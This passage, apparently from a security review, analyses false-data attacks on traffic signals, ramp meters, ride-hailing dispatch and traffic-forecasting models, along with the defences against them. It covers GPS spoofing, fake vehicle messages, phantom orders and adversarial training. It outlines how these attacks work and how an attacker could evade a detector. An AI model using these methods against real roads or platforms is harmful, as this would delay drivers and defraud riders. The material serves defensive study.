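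Using the surrogate, an attacker increased total delay by 19% with one false vehicle per plan and by 23% with up to ten. These figures are much lower than 68%, but the attacker's knowledge wasn't the only difference between the two studies. Huang and colleagues also simulated different traffic, and their attacker looked for the largest change in the signal plan, which isn't always the one that causes the most delay. In other simulations of falsified data, Feng, Huang and colleagues found that some ineffective attacks might improve traffic.

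### Signals that learn by trial and error

Newer controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which lights to switch. Earlier attacks on them generally required several colluding vehicles, access to the model's internals or a view of the whole junction. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, from October 2026, gave the attacker control of reports from only one road into a simulated junction in Cologne.

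The controller chose a new setting every ten seconds based on the reported queues and waiting times. Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average. The average rose to 15.4 seconds with up to ten false vehicles in each of the two lanes on the attacker's approach, and to 27.2 seconds with up to 20. In the ten-vehicle attack, the attacker's approach received 66% of the green time, up from 46%. The wait there fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A driver could therefore use the attack to save a little time by delaying drivers on the other approaches.

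The attack increased waiting times by the largest factor when traffic was light. With 20% less traffic than usual, 20 false vehicles per lane multiplied the average wait by 7.1, compared with 3.2 when there was 20% more traffic. The researchers trained five more controllers from scratch, and the attack harmed all of them.

Even under the larger attack, vehicles waited less than under the study's fixed timing plan, where the wait was 38.9 seconds. Switching to that plan during such an attack would have lengthened the wait, although a better-tuned fixed plan might have helped. A hypothetical attacker who could change every reading in either direction raised the wait above the fixed plan's, to 56.4 seconds.

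Even to attack a single approach, the attacker must either take over the equipment that reports its queues or pose as many vehicles at once. The paper doesn't claim that one car with a valid identity could appear as ten. But the earlier comparison with a surrogate model showed that the attacker doesn't need to know how the controller works. This weakens one defence that Huang and colleagues suggest, adding small random changes to the signal timings so that attackers can't learn the program.

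### False queue and volume estimates

Many signals divide green time according to estimated queues or volumes rather than by following individual vehicles, so an attacker only has to distort the estimate, as in the queue-estimation attack by Wang and colleagues. In their survey, they warn that errors in volume estimates can also lead to bad timing plans.

Suppose a main road carries 900 vehicles an hour and a side road 300, and the controller divides 60 seconds of green in proportion to volume. Each cycle lasts 70 seconds, including the changes between greens, and one vehicle can leave every two seconds. About 17.5 vehicles arrive on the main road in each cycle.

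| Reported side-road volume (vehicles per hour) | Main-road green (seconds) | Vehicles it can release per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (true) | 45 | 22.5 |
| 600 | 36 | 18 |
| 900 | 30 | 15 |

If false data doubles the reported side-road volume, the main road can still just handle its traffic. If it triples the reported volume, the main-road queue grows by 2.5 vehicles per cycle, or nearly 130 in an hour. If engineers use the false counts to set a permanent timing plan, the queue will return every day until they correct the plan.

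False counts can also come from compromised road detectors. Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework* describes how a security researcher used a cheap wireless device to break into New York City's wireless vehicle detectors. The flaws would have let anyone send false data to the traffic control system. According to the security company IOActive (2014), attackers could use such flaws to make green lights last too long or not long enough, or to stop lights from turning green, depending on how the signals were set up.

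### Breaking into the signal itself

An attacker who controls the signal hardware can change the lights without falsifying any traffic data. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) changed traffic lights on command at a real junction in Michigan, with the road agency's cooperation. The agency ran nearly 100 signals over an unencrypted wireless network, and its equipment still used the manufacturers' default passwords. Anyone with access to one point on the network could send commands to any junction.

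Even then, the researchers couldn't turn all the lights green. A separate safety unit in the roadside cabinet is physically wired to allow only certain greens together. If the controller sends a forbidden combination or too short a yellow, the unit overrides it and sets the lights flashing. A technician has to reset them by hand, so an attacker could disable signals faster than the agency could repair them. An attacker could also cause jams with settings the unit permits, such as red in every direction.

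The same hardware restricts attacks that use false vehicle messages. They can change the timing of greens, but they can't create conflicting greens or make them shorter than the minimum or longer than the maximum. In August 2014, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) responded to the Michigan study with a *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) that reminded road agencies of known ways to protect the network between the control centre and the signals. Encryption and better passwords would have stopped the Michigan attack, but I-SIG is supposed to accept messages from passing cars, so it needs a different solution.

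The clearest evidence of what bad signal timings can do on real roads is a case in Los Angeles, where two traffic engineers deliberately lengthened the red lights at a few important junctions. Gordon, writing in Intertraffic, reports gridlock at the airport and on the Glendale Freeway, followed by days of congestion. A court sentenced both men to two years' probation in 2009. They had insider access and didn't use false data, but their case shows that a few altered signals can jam a large area.

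### Ramp meters

Many freeways use ramp meters, which are traffic lights that release cars from an on-ramp at a controlled rate. When sensors show that the freeway is filling up, the meters release fewer cars. If 12 cars a minute reach a ramp and a false reading cuts the release rate from 12 cars a minute to 4, the queue grows by 8 cars a minute and reaches 160 after 20 minutes. Traffic on the freeway itself may flow better than before. If false readings instead showed a full freeway as empty, the meters would let in too many cars.

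Reilly, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Creating complex congestion patterns via multi-objective optimal freeway traffic control*, studied how precisely an attacker could place a jam after taking over the meters. They simulated 19.4 miles of Interstate 15 in San Diego with nine on-ramps. The attacker wanted a jam about ten miles long between 8:20 and 8:40 in the morning, with as little congestion as possible elsewhere. The software chose release rates to minimise

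−α × (density inside the target) + (1 − α) × (density outside it)

where density is the number of vehicles per mile, added up over every stretch of road and every moment. A larger α gives more weight to creating the jam. At α = 0.9, the target area was more congested than at 0.3, but the jam also spread beyond it. On an invented 60-mile freeway with more ramps, the researchers even arranged jams to spell "CAL" in Morse code.

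This precision depends on full control of the meters and a good prediction of demand. The model also ignores limits on the rates that real meters can use and the possibility that impatient drivers will run a red light. In their slides *Traffic Jams on Demand*, Reilly and Martin say that spoofing sensors can produce a narrower range of traffic conditions than controlling the meters directly, because the attacker has to work through the meters' normal program.

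Reilly and colleagues describe how an attacker could use spoofing to keep other cars off a freeway and drive faster. False sensor readings would make the freeway look full, so ramp meters would hold cars back. False phone positions would make navigation apps send other drivers elsewhere. The paper doesn't measure how well the combined attack would work.

Operators may notice an attack through traffic cameras, because false data from road sensors doesn't change the camera images. In a scenario that Vanderbilt University (2014) described for a public demonstration, a hacker uses false data to stop traffic, but a control-centre manager sees on camera that the meters are behaving strangely. Staff then find where the false data is entering and operate the meters by hand. Because this was a planned demonstration, it can't show how quickly a real control centre would react.

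### What roadside units and control centres send to vehicles

Roadside units also send information to cars, including the colour of each light and the time left before it changes. If a false vehicle message has distorted the signal plan, the unit broadcasts the distorted plan accurately. An attacker who controls the unit could instead broadcast a false countdown, which might trigger a needless red-light warning or suppress a necessary one.

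Control centres reach more drivers. Some navigation devices use the traffic reports that centres broadcast, so a false report could send drivers onto a slower route, as a false travel time does in an app. Reilly and colleagues rate an attack on a control centre as complex and expensive, but they also rate it as giving the attacker a high level of control. They rate an attack on a single sensor as cheap and moderately complex, with little control.

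The radio range in the I-SIG studies was about 300 metres, which limits the reach of one compromised roadside unit. Newer systems also send messages over mobile networks. USDOT's *ITS JPO at 2026 ITS America Conference & Expo* (2026) describes a Michigan deployment that combines the two along two major roads. A false message that entered the mobile network could reach vehicles far beyond one junction.

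### Why a signed message can still be false

Connected vehicles sign their messages with digital certificates. A roadside unit can use the signature to check that the sender holds a valid certificate and that nobody has changed the message on the way. This stops an outsider from inventing vehicles with an ordinary radio. But an owner can tamper with the car's radio, or with the internal network that supplies the car's speed and position, and the car will then put a valid signature on false data.

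The receiver therefore also has to check whether the contents are plausible. I-SIG checked only that the reported position was within the junction's boundaries. Huang and colleagues suggest looking for unusual behaviour, which could expose some vehicles that falsely claim a late arrival. A car 300 metres away and travelling at 35 mph should arrive in about 19 seconds. To claim it will take 60 seconds, it has to report a speed of about 11 mph, and to claim 130 seconds, about 5 mph. Such speeds are suspicious on a clear road but normal in a queue.

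Chen and colleagues doubt that checking the vehicle's own messages would be enough, because the attacker can invent a trip that looks normal. They recommend comparing the messages with data the attacker can't easily control, such as readings from cameras or the loops already buried at many stop lines. If a plan is based on 30 queued vehicles but the loop detects no more after the first five, the controller could end the green early. The false message would still waste a few seconds, but much less than a full green.

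When a check fails, the failure needs to be reported to other parts of the system. SAE International's standard *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines how equipment should report suspicious messages. "V2X" means vehicle-to-everything communication, and "misbehaviour" includes both faults and attacks. A common format lets a central service combine reports from many places, which could reveal a car that repeatedly announces its arrival but never appears. In Europe, ETSI's *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024) sets out tests for similar reports.

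These standards don't guarantee that equipment will recognise a false message. In the United States, testing across manufacturers was still under way in 2026. USDOT's May newsletter, *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026), announced that FHWA would test misbehaviour detection and reporting on several manufacturers' equipment in June.

### How much of this is on the road in 2026?

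American road agencies are installing the equipment, but mostly for narrower purposes than I-SIG's. USDOT (2024) published a national plan to speed up deployment, and a $60 million federal programme supports sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. According to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), the Texas and Utah sites demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026, and Arizona's demonstration was due later in the year. The Texas and Utah systems gave emergency vehicles priority at signals and warned drivers about red lights and pedestrians. Utah's also gave buses priority and sent travel information to vehicles.

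Plans for the Arizona site include 750 roadside units but only 400 vehicle radios, all for fleet vehicles, according to a USDOT presentation. METRO Magazine reports that Georgia has more than 1,200 signalised junctions with connected-vehicle technology. Neither figure shows how many signals use vehicle messages to set their green times, as the I-SIG attack requires.

Because so few vehicles are equipped, a signal that did plan this way would have to estimate most of its traffic, and an attacker could exploit that estimate by faking a queue. False priority requests are a more immediate concern for the systems in the 2026 demonstrations. An agency can limit these requests to buses, ambulances and other vehicles it knows, which makes them easier to control than messages from the general public. But a certificate can't verify an ambulance's reported location, so a compromised fleet vehicle could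 still turn lights green for a trip it isn't making.

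## How does false data disturb ride-hailing dispatch?

A ride-hailing platform forecasts how long each available driver would take to reach each waiting rider and how many people will request rides in each part of the city. It uses these forecasts to match drivers with riders, move idle drivers to where it expects requests, and set prices.

In most of the research that *A generalized ride-matching approach for sustainable shared mobility* (2021) reviews, one central system assigns all the ride requests. A simple version calculates the pickup time for every possible pair of driver and rider, then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total pickup time.

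Moving idle drivers depends more on the demand forecast. *Towards an Efficient and Secure Ride-Hailing Service* (Lei, 2025) describes a model trained to recommend pickup locations to empty vehicles, which reduced the distance they drove without a passenger. Suppose a platform has 20 idle drivers who can each serve five riders an hour, and it expects 60 requests an hour in the north of the city and 40 in the south. It sends 12 drivers north and 8 south, which is exactly enough. If false orders raise the southern forecast to 90, a proportional split sends 8 north and 12 south. The northern drivers can then serve only 40 of their 60 riders, while some drivers in the south have nobody to pick up. This mismatch occurs even if the false orders have stopped by then.

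Surge pricing multiplies fares when demand exceeds the supply of drivers, as Fortune (2022) explained after a shooting at a Brooklyn subway station. Fares rose there when people received emergency alerts to avoid the area, and Uber and Lyft then turned surge pricing off. An attacker can trigger a surge by adding false ride requests or by making it seem that fewer drivers are available.

### One false pickup time

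Suppose two drivers are near two riders, with these true pickup times in minutes:

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 3 | 7 |
| Driver B | 6 | 4 |

The platform sends driver A to rider 1 and driver B to rider 2, for a total pickup time of 7 minutes. If false speed reports make A's road to rider 1 look jammed, the forecast for that pickup rises from 3 minutes to 12. The original pairing now appears to take 16 minutes and the alternative 13, so the platform swaps the drivers. A takes 7 minutes to reach rider 2, and B takes 6 to reach rider 1. Each rider waits three minutes longer than under the original pairing, which adds six minutes in total.

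An error of less than six minutes would have changed nothing. In general, if a platform minimises total pickup time, an error in one pickup time can increase the total for that round of matching by at most the size of the error. But one false road speed can change many pickup times at once. If ten pickups use the same road, a six-minute error in its travel time could add as much as an hour of driving. The delay can also carry over into the next round, because drivers who take longer to reach their riders finish their trips later.

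A driver who fakes their position changes their estimated pickup time for every rider. If driver B appears to be one minute from rider 1 and eight from rider 2, the original pairing of A with rider 1 and B with rider 2 seems to take 11 minutes in total, and the swap only 8. The dispatcher therefore gives rider 1 to B, which pays B more if rider 1 is going to the airport and rider 2 is going around the corner. Rider 1 expects a car in one minute but waits six.

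### Drivers who fake their position or go offline

In *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers*, the U.S. Attorney's Office alleged that two men sold hacked phones and apps to more than 800 drivers between November 2018 and August 2024. One app, Fake GPS, made drivers appear to be in areas with surge prices, or let them join a queue in a place where they weren't. Another, Screwber, showed drivers each rider's destination and approximate fare before they accepted, so they could take only the best trips.

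With these tools, the drivers allegedly earned about $40 million from riders, or around $50,000 each. Part of that probably came from trips they would have driven anyway. According to GDELT Cloud's *Developers of NYC 'Screwber' app sentenced to 2 years* (2026), a record of news reports, both developers pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy.

Fake positions should work best when few drivers use them, because each driver who pretends to be in a surge area adds to the apparent supply there, which should lower the surge price. The area where the driver really is appears to have one fewer driver, so riders there may pay more than they should.

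Drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, manipulated prices without faking anything on their phones. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two so that the platform would find no drivers available, according to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*. The car park held 120 to 150 drivers at busy times. One driver told ABC7 News that the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 before they switched the apps back on. Lyft threatened to deactivate drivers who did this. Uber said the practice wasn't widespread and it had systems to prevent it elsewhere, but WJLA then reported it in other cities, according to Complex (2019).

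Some taxi drivers at New York's JFK airport instead paid to skip the queue. Hackers broke into the dispatch system, and two local men charged $10 for each move to the front. Newsday reports that drivers skipped the queue for up to 1,000 trips a day between 2019 and 2021. The two men received prison sentences of four and two years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Queens Men Sentenced To Prison For Conspiring*. The attack changed the queue directly rather than through a forecast, but it suggests that many drivers will pay for an unfair advantage.

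### Phantom orders in Moscow and San Francisco

On the morning of 1 September 2022, attackers used false orders to send taxis to Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into central Moscow. The ride-hailing service, Yandex Taxi, said "several dozen drivers" had received bulk orders. Newsweek reported that the company confirmed the hack and said it had fixed the vulnerability. Twitter accounts claiming to belong to the hacker collective Anonymous took responsibility, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022).

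Accounts of the delay differ. Engadget reports that part of the street stood still for about 40 minutes. Security Affairs (2022) says the attack blocked the street completely for more than two hours, but also quotes Forbes Russia as saying that drivers spent about 40 minutes in the jam. The street was already congested, so the false orders may not have caused all of the delay. Still, this is one of the few cases in which false data sent to a transport service has been shown to put real vehicles in a jam.

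The best-documented case with driverless taxis was a prank in July 2025, when the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco and they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in. The cars waited about ten minutes, according to KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025). Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025) and eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning.

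The group therefore paid $250 to keep 50 cars waiting for a combined total of about eight hours, not counting the time spent driving there and back. Walz compared the effect to the end of a big concert, which is fair because the accounts, phones and positions were all real, and the only false information was that the people wanted rides. Checks for fake phones, like those used against Sybil attacks on maps, wouldn't have stopped the group.

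In the prank that Hong (2026) discusses in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos*, nobody broke into a car or falsified its sensors, so better protection of the vehicles wouldn't have helped. Hong nevertheless treats the prank as a warning about robotaxi cybersecurity.

### Draining a rival's fleet

A rival company could also place false orders to make a competitor's cars unavailable and win its customers. This is a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a service with requests so that real customers can't use it. Bayen (2015) presented an analysis of this threat as *ZUbers against ZLyfts Apocalypse*, and Yuan, Thai and Bayen (2016) published it as a conference paper. *Resiliency of Mobility-as-a-Service Systems to Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Thai, Bayen and Yuan, 2018) is the fullest version.

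They built on an established queueing model of taxi fleets. In the version that Zhang and Pavone (2014), in *A Queueing Network Approach to the Analysis and Control of Mobility-On-Demand Systems*, used, the fleet is a closed Jackson network, a set of connected queues among which a fixed number of vehicles circulates. Each area of the city has a queue of vehicles waiting for riders. When a rider appears and a vehicle is waiting, the vehicle drives to the rider's destination and joins the queue there. When no vehicle is waiting, the rider gives up. The number of riders the company loses per hour is

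Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − Aᵢ)

where λᵢ is the number of riders who appear in area i per hour, and Aᵢ is the probability that at least one vehicle is waiting there. If 100 riders an hour appear in an area and an attack cuts availability from 95% to 60%, the company loses 40 of them instead of 5.

An efficient fleet has few vehicles to spare. *Control of Robotic Mobility-On-Demand Systems* (2014) applied a similar model to 439,950 Manhattan taxi trips from one day in 2012 and estimated that 8,000 driverless vehicles could meet 95% of the demand. New York had over 13,300 taxis at the time. The smaller fleet would cost less to run, but each vehicle an attacker tied up would disrupt service more.

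The attacker uses fake reservations to control a fraction of the vehicles, choosing where to place the reservations and where to send the cars so that the company loses as many riders as possible in the long run. Solving for all these choices at once is difficult, so the 2015 version used block-coordinate descent, which improves one group of choices while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next. The method could clear taxis from whichever areas the attacker chose. To demonstrate this, the researchers simulated taxi shortages across Manhattan in the shape of the "Cal" logo of their university, Berkeley.

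The attacker's returns diminished as the attack grew. The early version, which used 75 million New York taxi trips, found that a cost of more than $15 would remove the financial incentive to attack. The 2018 version, calibrated on a billion rides, produced the same figure. A platform could impose much of that cost through cancellation fees.

That figure applies to an attacker who wants to make money in New York. Waymo charged $5, a third of that figure, but even a $15 charge would have brought the cost of the prank to only $750. The participants weren't trying to make a profit. The Moscow attackers weren't either, if they acted in support of Ukraine, as the Anonymous accounts claimed.

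Lei and Ukkusuri (2024) added a traffic simulator in *Adversarial booking attack for autonomous on-demand mobility services*. Their attacker uses several accounts to place trip requests chosen to reduce the number of successful matches and to send as much traffic as possible into one area. They tested the attack with real New York trip records. Lei's dissertation reports that optimised attacks on matching significantly worsened service and increased congestion.

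Hostile vehicles within a fleet can also reduce the supply of rides. In *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop* (2025), which used ride requests from San Francisco, unserved requests accumulated once the share of hostile vehicles passed a threshold.

### Which attacks corrupt a forecast?

A flood of orders can empty an area of taxis even when every forecast is accurate. The next table groups real cases by what the platform got wrong. The Record's *Brazilian gang defrauds Uber, Lyft, DoorDash using GPS spoofing and stolen IDs* describes one of these cases, in which a gang sold drivers location-spoofing technology to make their trips look longer.

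| Case | What was false | Effect on estimates and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake GPS | Drivers' positions | Corrupts pickup times and the supply in each area |
| Reagan National | The number of available drivers | Corrupts the supply estimate that sets the price |
| Trips made to look longer | The recorded route | Could corrupt travel times learned from past trips |
| Yandex Taxi, Moscow | The orders | None reported; a flood of orders |
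| Waymo, San Francisco | The intention to ride | None reported; a flood of orders |
| JFK taxi queue | The order of the queue | None |

The two floods of orders could have become attacks on a forecast if the platforms had later used them to predict demand. A model trained on Walz's 50 orders might learn to send cars to that dead end at dusk, though one evening would have little effect among months of training data. Neither company has reported such an effect.

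Experiments on demand forecasts are also rare. In the closest one, *Passenger spoofing attack for artificial Intelligence-based Mobility-as-a-Service* (Chu and Guo, 2023) fed false passenger information to an AI system that matches people with transport services. The system lost about 70% of its profit in tests on New York data. The attack corrupted the inputs to the system's decisions rather than a forecast of demand by area. The Beijing crowd-flow attack by Ali and colleagues did target a forecast for each area, but the forecast was of people's movements, and the experiment didn't include dispatch.

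Zhu and colleagues suggest that colluding drivers could skew speed forecasts in their own favour, but nobody seems to have tested this. Their experiment lowered predicted speeds across a whole network and included no drivers, orders or earnings. The drivers in the Fake GPS case lied about their locations to collect surge fares, but prosecutors didn't allege that they had changed any speed forecast.

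In the first matching example, B would get rider 1 without faking a position if B's friends reported crawling traffic on A's road. But the friends would need to be on that road, or appear to be, just before a valuable request arrives. True speeds from honest drivers would also weaken the effect, as they do with fake jams on a map, so the scheme seems most practical on quiet roads near a place with predictable demand, such as an airport or a stadium. To test it, researchers would have to connect a speed forecaster to a dispatch system and compare the colluders' earnings with those of honest drivers.

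### What payments and trip records can reveal

False taxi orders can cost an attacker money, whereas faking a slow car on a navigation app is free. An order usually requires an account and a payment method, and the platform can charge for a cancellation. Placing many false orders is therefore expensive for attackers who use their own money, but not for those who use stolen cards or get around the payment system.

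Fees also fail to deter false trips when the rider and the driver work together. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes "ride collusion", in which a passenger requests a ride, the driver accepts it, and the app records a completed trip although nobody travelled. If any other driver gets the request, the passenger cancels. If the fare is $20 and the platform keeps a quarter of it, the false trip costs the pair only $5. A platform that removes cancelled orders before training its demand model would still include the false trip, because its record contains a request, a driver and a payment.

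Trip records can miss real journeys too. The same survey describes drivers in Sri Lanka who avoid commission by agreeing a lower price with the passenger, marking the trip as complete in the app and then driving to the destination. The platform therefore records the trip as ending too early. If the practice were common in one area, the platform could underestimate how long its drivers there would be busy.

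Requiring payment doesn't prevent position-faking, because the driver completes a real trip and a real passenger pays for it. Trip records are more useful for detecting it. In the second matching example, B claimed to be one minute from rider 1 but took six. Traffic or a wrong turn could explain one late pickup, but a driver who is repeatedly late after accepting surge trips looks suspicious. The sellers of Fake GPS seem to have understood the risk of detection. They advised drivers who needed it for the airport to use it once a day, and installed old versions of the ride-hailing app that lacked newer security features.

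The drivers at Reagan National left even less evidence, because they placed no false orders, cancelled no trips and reported no false positions. A single driver who goes offline for two minutes may be taking a break, so only a comparison of when many drivers went offline could reveal that they were acting together.

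## Which defences work, and what do they leave exposed?

Sensor readings have no payment or trip records to check them against, so researchers have mostly tried to make the forecaster itself harder to mislead, almost always through adversarial training, as Zhang notes. This training works well against attacks like those in the training data, but much less well against false readings that resemble a traffic jam. Detectors and independent data reduce the error further but don't eliminate it.

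### Training on falsified readings

Adversarial training adds an opponent to the ordinary search for the parameters θ that give the smallest forecast error:

min over θ: max over X′ within the budget: ℓ(f_θ(X′), Y)

The inner step searches for the permitted false readings X′ that cause the largest error ℓ. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The true future speeds Y stay the same, so the model learns to predict real traffic from false readings.

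Suppose traffic on a road stays at 60 mph while its sensor falsely reports 35. A model that repeats the latest reading is wrong by 25 mph. Training a model on many such cases makes it rely more on neighbouring sensors and earlier readings, but it may then react more slowly when the sensor correctly reports a slowdown.

In an early study, Liu, Liu and Jiang trained Graph WaveNet on their own attack and reduced its error under attack on PEMS-BAY from about 6.15 to 2.45 mph. Its error on true readings rose only from 2.03 to 2.09 mph. Penalising large weights, a common way to make models less sensitive, failed to protect the forecaster. The main comparison covered attacks on random sensors and on sensors chosen by their position in the graph, but not the stronger attack that chose sensors by saliency.

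### Reinforced dynamic adversarial training

Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, studied which sensors to falsify during training. Falsifying 80% of the sensors made training unstable and caused the model to overfit, while falsifying 10% gave a steadier result. Always falsifying the same well-connected sensors left the model exposed to attacks on other sensors.

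Their method trains a second neural network to choose the sensors. It selects them one at a time, adds random noise to their readings and measures the forecast error. Its reward is this error minus the error from sensors chosen by saliency. The error alone would be a misleading reward because it falls as the forecaster improves, even when the choices are getting better.

The chosen sensors keep changing, so the forecaster can forget what it learned from earlier ones. To prevent this, the training loss has two parts:

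ℓ(f(X′), Y) + 0.4 × ℓ(f(X′), f_prev(X))

The first part compares the forecast from false readings with the traffic that actually followed. The second compares the same forecast with the one that the previous version of the model, f_prev, made from true readings.

The table shows Graph WaveNet's error when an attacker falsifies 20% of the sensors, twice the share falsified in training. Errors are in mph for PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4.

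| Training | PEMS-BAY, no attack | PEMS-BAY, random sensors | PEMS-BAY, high saliency | PeMS-D4, no attack | PeMS-D4, random sensors | PeMS-D4, high saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 6.42 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 84.8 | 106.2 |
| Standard adversarial | 1.89 | 2.19 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Reinforced dynamic | 1.80 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.5 |

Standard adversarial training provides nearly all of the protection. On PEMS-BAY, the newer method improves on it by 0.1 to 0.2 mph, which is close to the variation between training runs. On PeMS-D4, the newer method is slightly better under attack and slightly worse without one.

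### False jams get past this training

Zhang tested reinforced dynamic adversarial training against the jam-shaped attack on a five-sensor corridor. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the training reduced the corridor error only from 41.1 to 39.7 mph. In five of the 15 combinations of forecaster and data set, the model with this training did worse than the one with no defence. For example, the error for STAGGCN on PeMS-D4 was 145.0 vehicles per five minutes with the training and 137.2 without it.

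The training did little against this attack in most of the combinations, and Zhang calls it "nearly useless". With STTN, however, the training roughly halved the corridor error on PEMS-BAY, from 40.2 to 20.4 mph, and cut it from 36.9 to 13.6 vehicles on PeMS-D4.

The training did protect the model in the 2023 test on random sensors, but that was a different kind of attack. It raised the average error on PEMS-BAY by 0.22 mph. Averaging over the whole network doesn't fully explain why the increase was so small. Even if all of it had been at the 65 falsified sensors, their forecasts would have worsened by only 1.1 mph on average.

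One likely reason is that randomly chosen sensors often have neighbours that still report correct data, so a forecaster can learn to rely on those instead. The jam-shaped attack falsifies the neighbours' readings too, and the false data looks like real congestion, which the model must not learn to ignore.

Training on the jam-shaped attack itself helped much more in some cases. It reduced Graph WaveNet's corridor error to 14.3 mph on PEMS-BAY, but only from 30.5 to 29.3 mph on METR-LA. The protection also weakened when the false jam covered a wider area than in training. For STGCN on PEMS-BAY, the error was 13.7 mph when the attacker falsified the corridor and its immediate neighbours. It rose to 25.6 mph when the attack reached two connections from the corridor, and to 34.8 mph at three.

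Adversarial training also did little for the state-space model in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. On the San Francisco traffic data, it reduced the model's error under attack from 0.0692 to 0.0655 but raised its error on true data from 0.0121 to 0.0127.

### How VetTraffic decides which readings to distrust

Zhang's own defence, VetTraffic, is a three-step method that adds a detector to a forecaster already trained on the jam-shaped attack.

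First, it calculates how far each reading differs from the readings upstream and downstream:

r_in = X − (average of upstream neighbours)

r_out = X − (average of downstream neighbours)

A residual is the sensor's speed minus the average speed of its neighbours in one direction. If a sensor reports 40 mph while its upstream neighbours average 66 mph and its downstream neighbours 64 mph, its residuals are −26 and −24 mph. It helps to keep the two directions separate because queues grow backwards from a bottleneck. At the back of a real queue, traffic is fast upstream but slow downstream, so only one residual is large. The detector also receives a measure of how abruptly the speed changes over time.

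Second, a neural network combines this evidence across connected sensors and gives each sensor a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

Third, a small network called an adapter uses the scores to adjust the forecaster's input:

X_new = X + adapter(X, suspicion, neighbour average, r_in, r_out)

The adapter's output starts at zero, so the forecaster initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes the detector and the adapter but not the forecaster's parameters. Training uses both true and falsified inputs, with labels that identify the falsified sensors. VetTraffic doesn't simply replace a suspicious reading with the neighbours' average, because the attacker may have falsified the neighbours as well.

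The next table gives the corridor error under the jam-shaped attack for eight of the 15 combinations. The attacker knew both the forecaster and the defence.

| Forecaster and data | No defence | Trained on this attack | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY (mph) | 41.1 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA (mph) | 30.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY (mph) | 47.3 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
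| STGCN, METR-LA (mph) | 29.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA (mph) | 41.2 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY (mph) | 40.2 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STTN, METR-LA (mph) | 29.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min) | 36.9 | 17.5 | 17.2 |

VetTraffic had a lower error than training on the attack alone in 13 of the 15 combinations. The errors were equal for STGCN on METR-LA, and VetTraffic's was slightly higher for STTN on the same data. Some of the improvements were very small. The comparison also doesn't include reinforced dynamic adversarial training, which had a lower error than VetTraffic for STTN on PeMS-D4, at 13.6 vehicles.

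Most of the improvement over an undefended model comes from training on the attack. For Graph WaveNet on the PEMS-BAY dataset, that training reduces the error by 26.8 mph, and adding the detector reduces it by another 2.4 mph.

Even with VetTraffic, an attack raises Graph WaveNet's corridor error on METR-LA from its normal 4.0 mph to 26.6 mph. If the forecast is that far below a true speed of 60 mph, a five-mile trip appears to take nine minutes instead of five. Zhang attributes the weak results on METR-LA to noise in the data, which makes false readings harder to distinguish from real ones.

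VetTraffic kept its advantage when the false jam was wider than in training, but its error also rose. When the attack reached three connections out, STGCN with the detector had an error of 32.8 mph on PEMS-BAY, only 2 mph lower than without it.

#### An attacker who tries to avoid detection

Zhang also tested an attacker who tries to distort the forecast while keeping the suspicion scores low. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, this raised VetTraffic's error from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Training alone gave an error of 14.2 mph in this test, so the attack removed about three-quarters of the detector's benefit. Zhang, however, says the attacker gains little, because an attack strong enough to move the forecast can't avoid being flagged.

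More computation also helped the attacker, raising the error steadily from 5.1 after 10 optimisation steps to 23.8 after 80. Zhang takes the steady rise as evidence that the defence does more than disrupt the attack's search. The main results used 40 steps, so 11.9 mph isn't the worst an attacker could do.

#### Real incidents that look like attacks

A detector is useful only if it doesn't mistake real congestion for an attack. Zhang tested a detector on the slowest quarter of the true inputs, and it flagged 0% of them, compared with 62% to 100% of attacks.

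That is a strong result for ordinary congestion, but the slowest quarter of traffic is probably mostly daily rush hours. A new crash is harder to distinguish from an attack. If a truck blocks a lane beside one sensor, that sensor may report 15 mph before the queue reaches the next sensor upstream, while traffic downstream still moves freely. Both residuals are then large, as they are when a single sensor is falsified. If the detector flags the reading, the speed forecast stays too high and the app may keep sending drivers towards the crash.

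Zhang acknowledges that the detector could flag a real event that resembles an attack. This risk should pass once the queue reaches other sensors, but a warning is most valuable in the first few minutes. Researchers could measure the risk by running the detector on recorded crashes, using police or road-agency logs to establish when each one happened.

Even rare false alarms would add up. A network of 325 sensors produces 93,600 readings a day at five-minute intervals. If the detector wrongly flagged one reading in a thousand, the operator would get about 94 false alarms a day.

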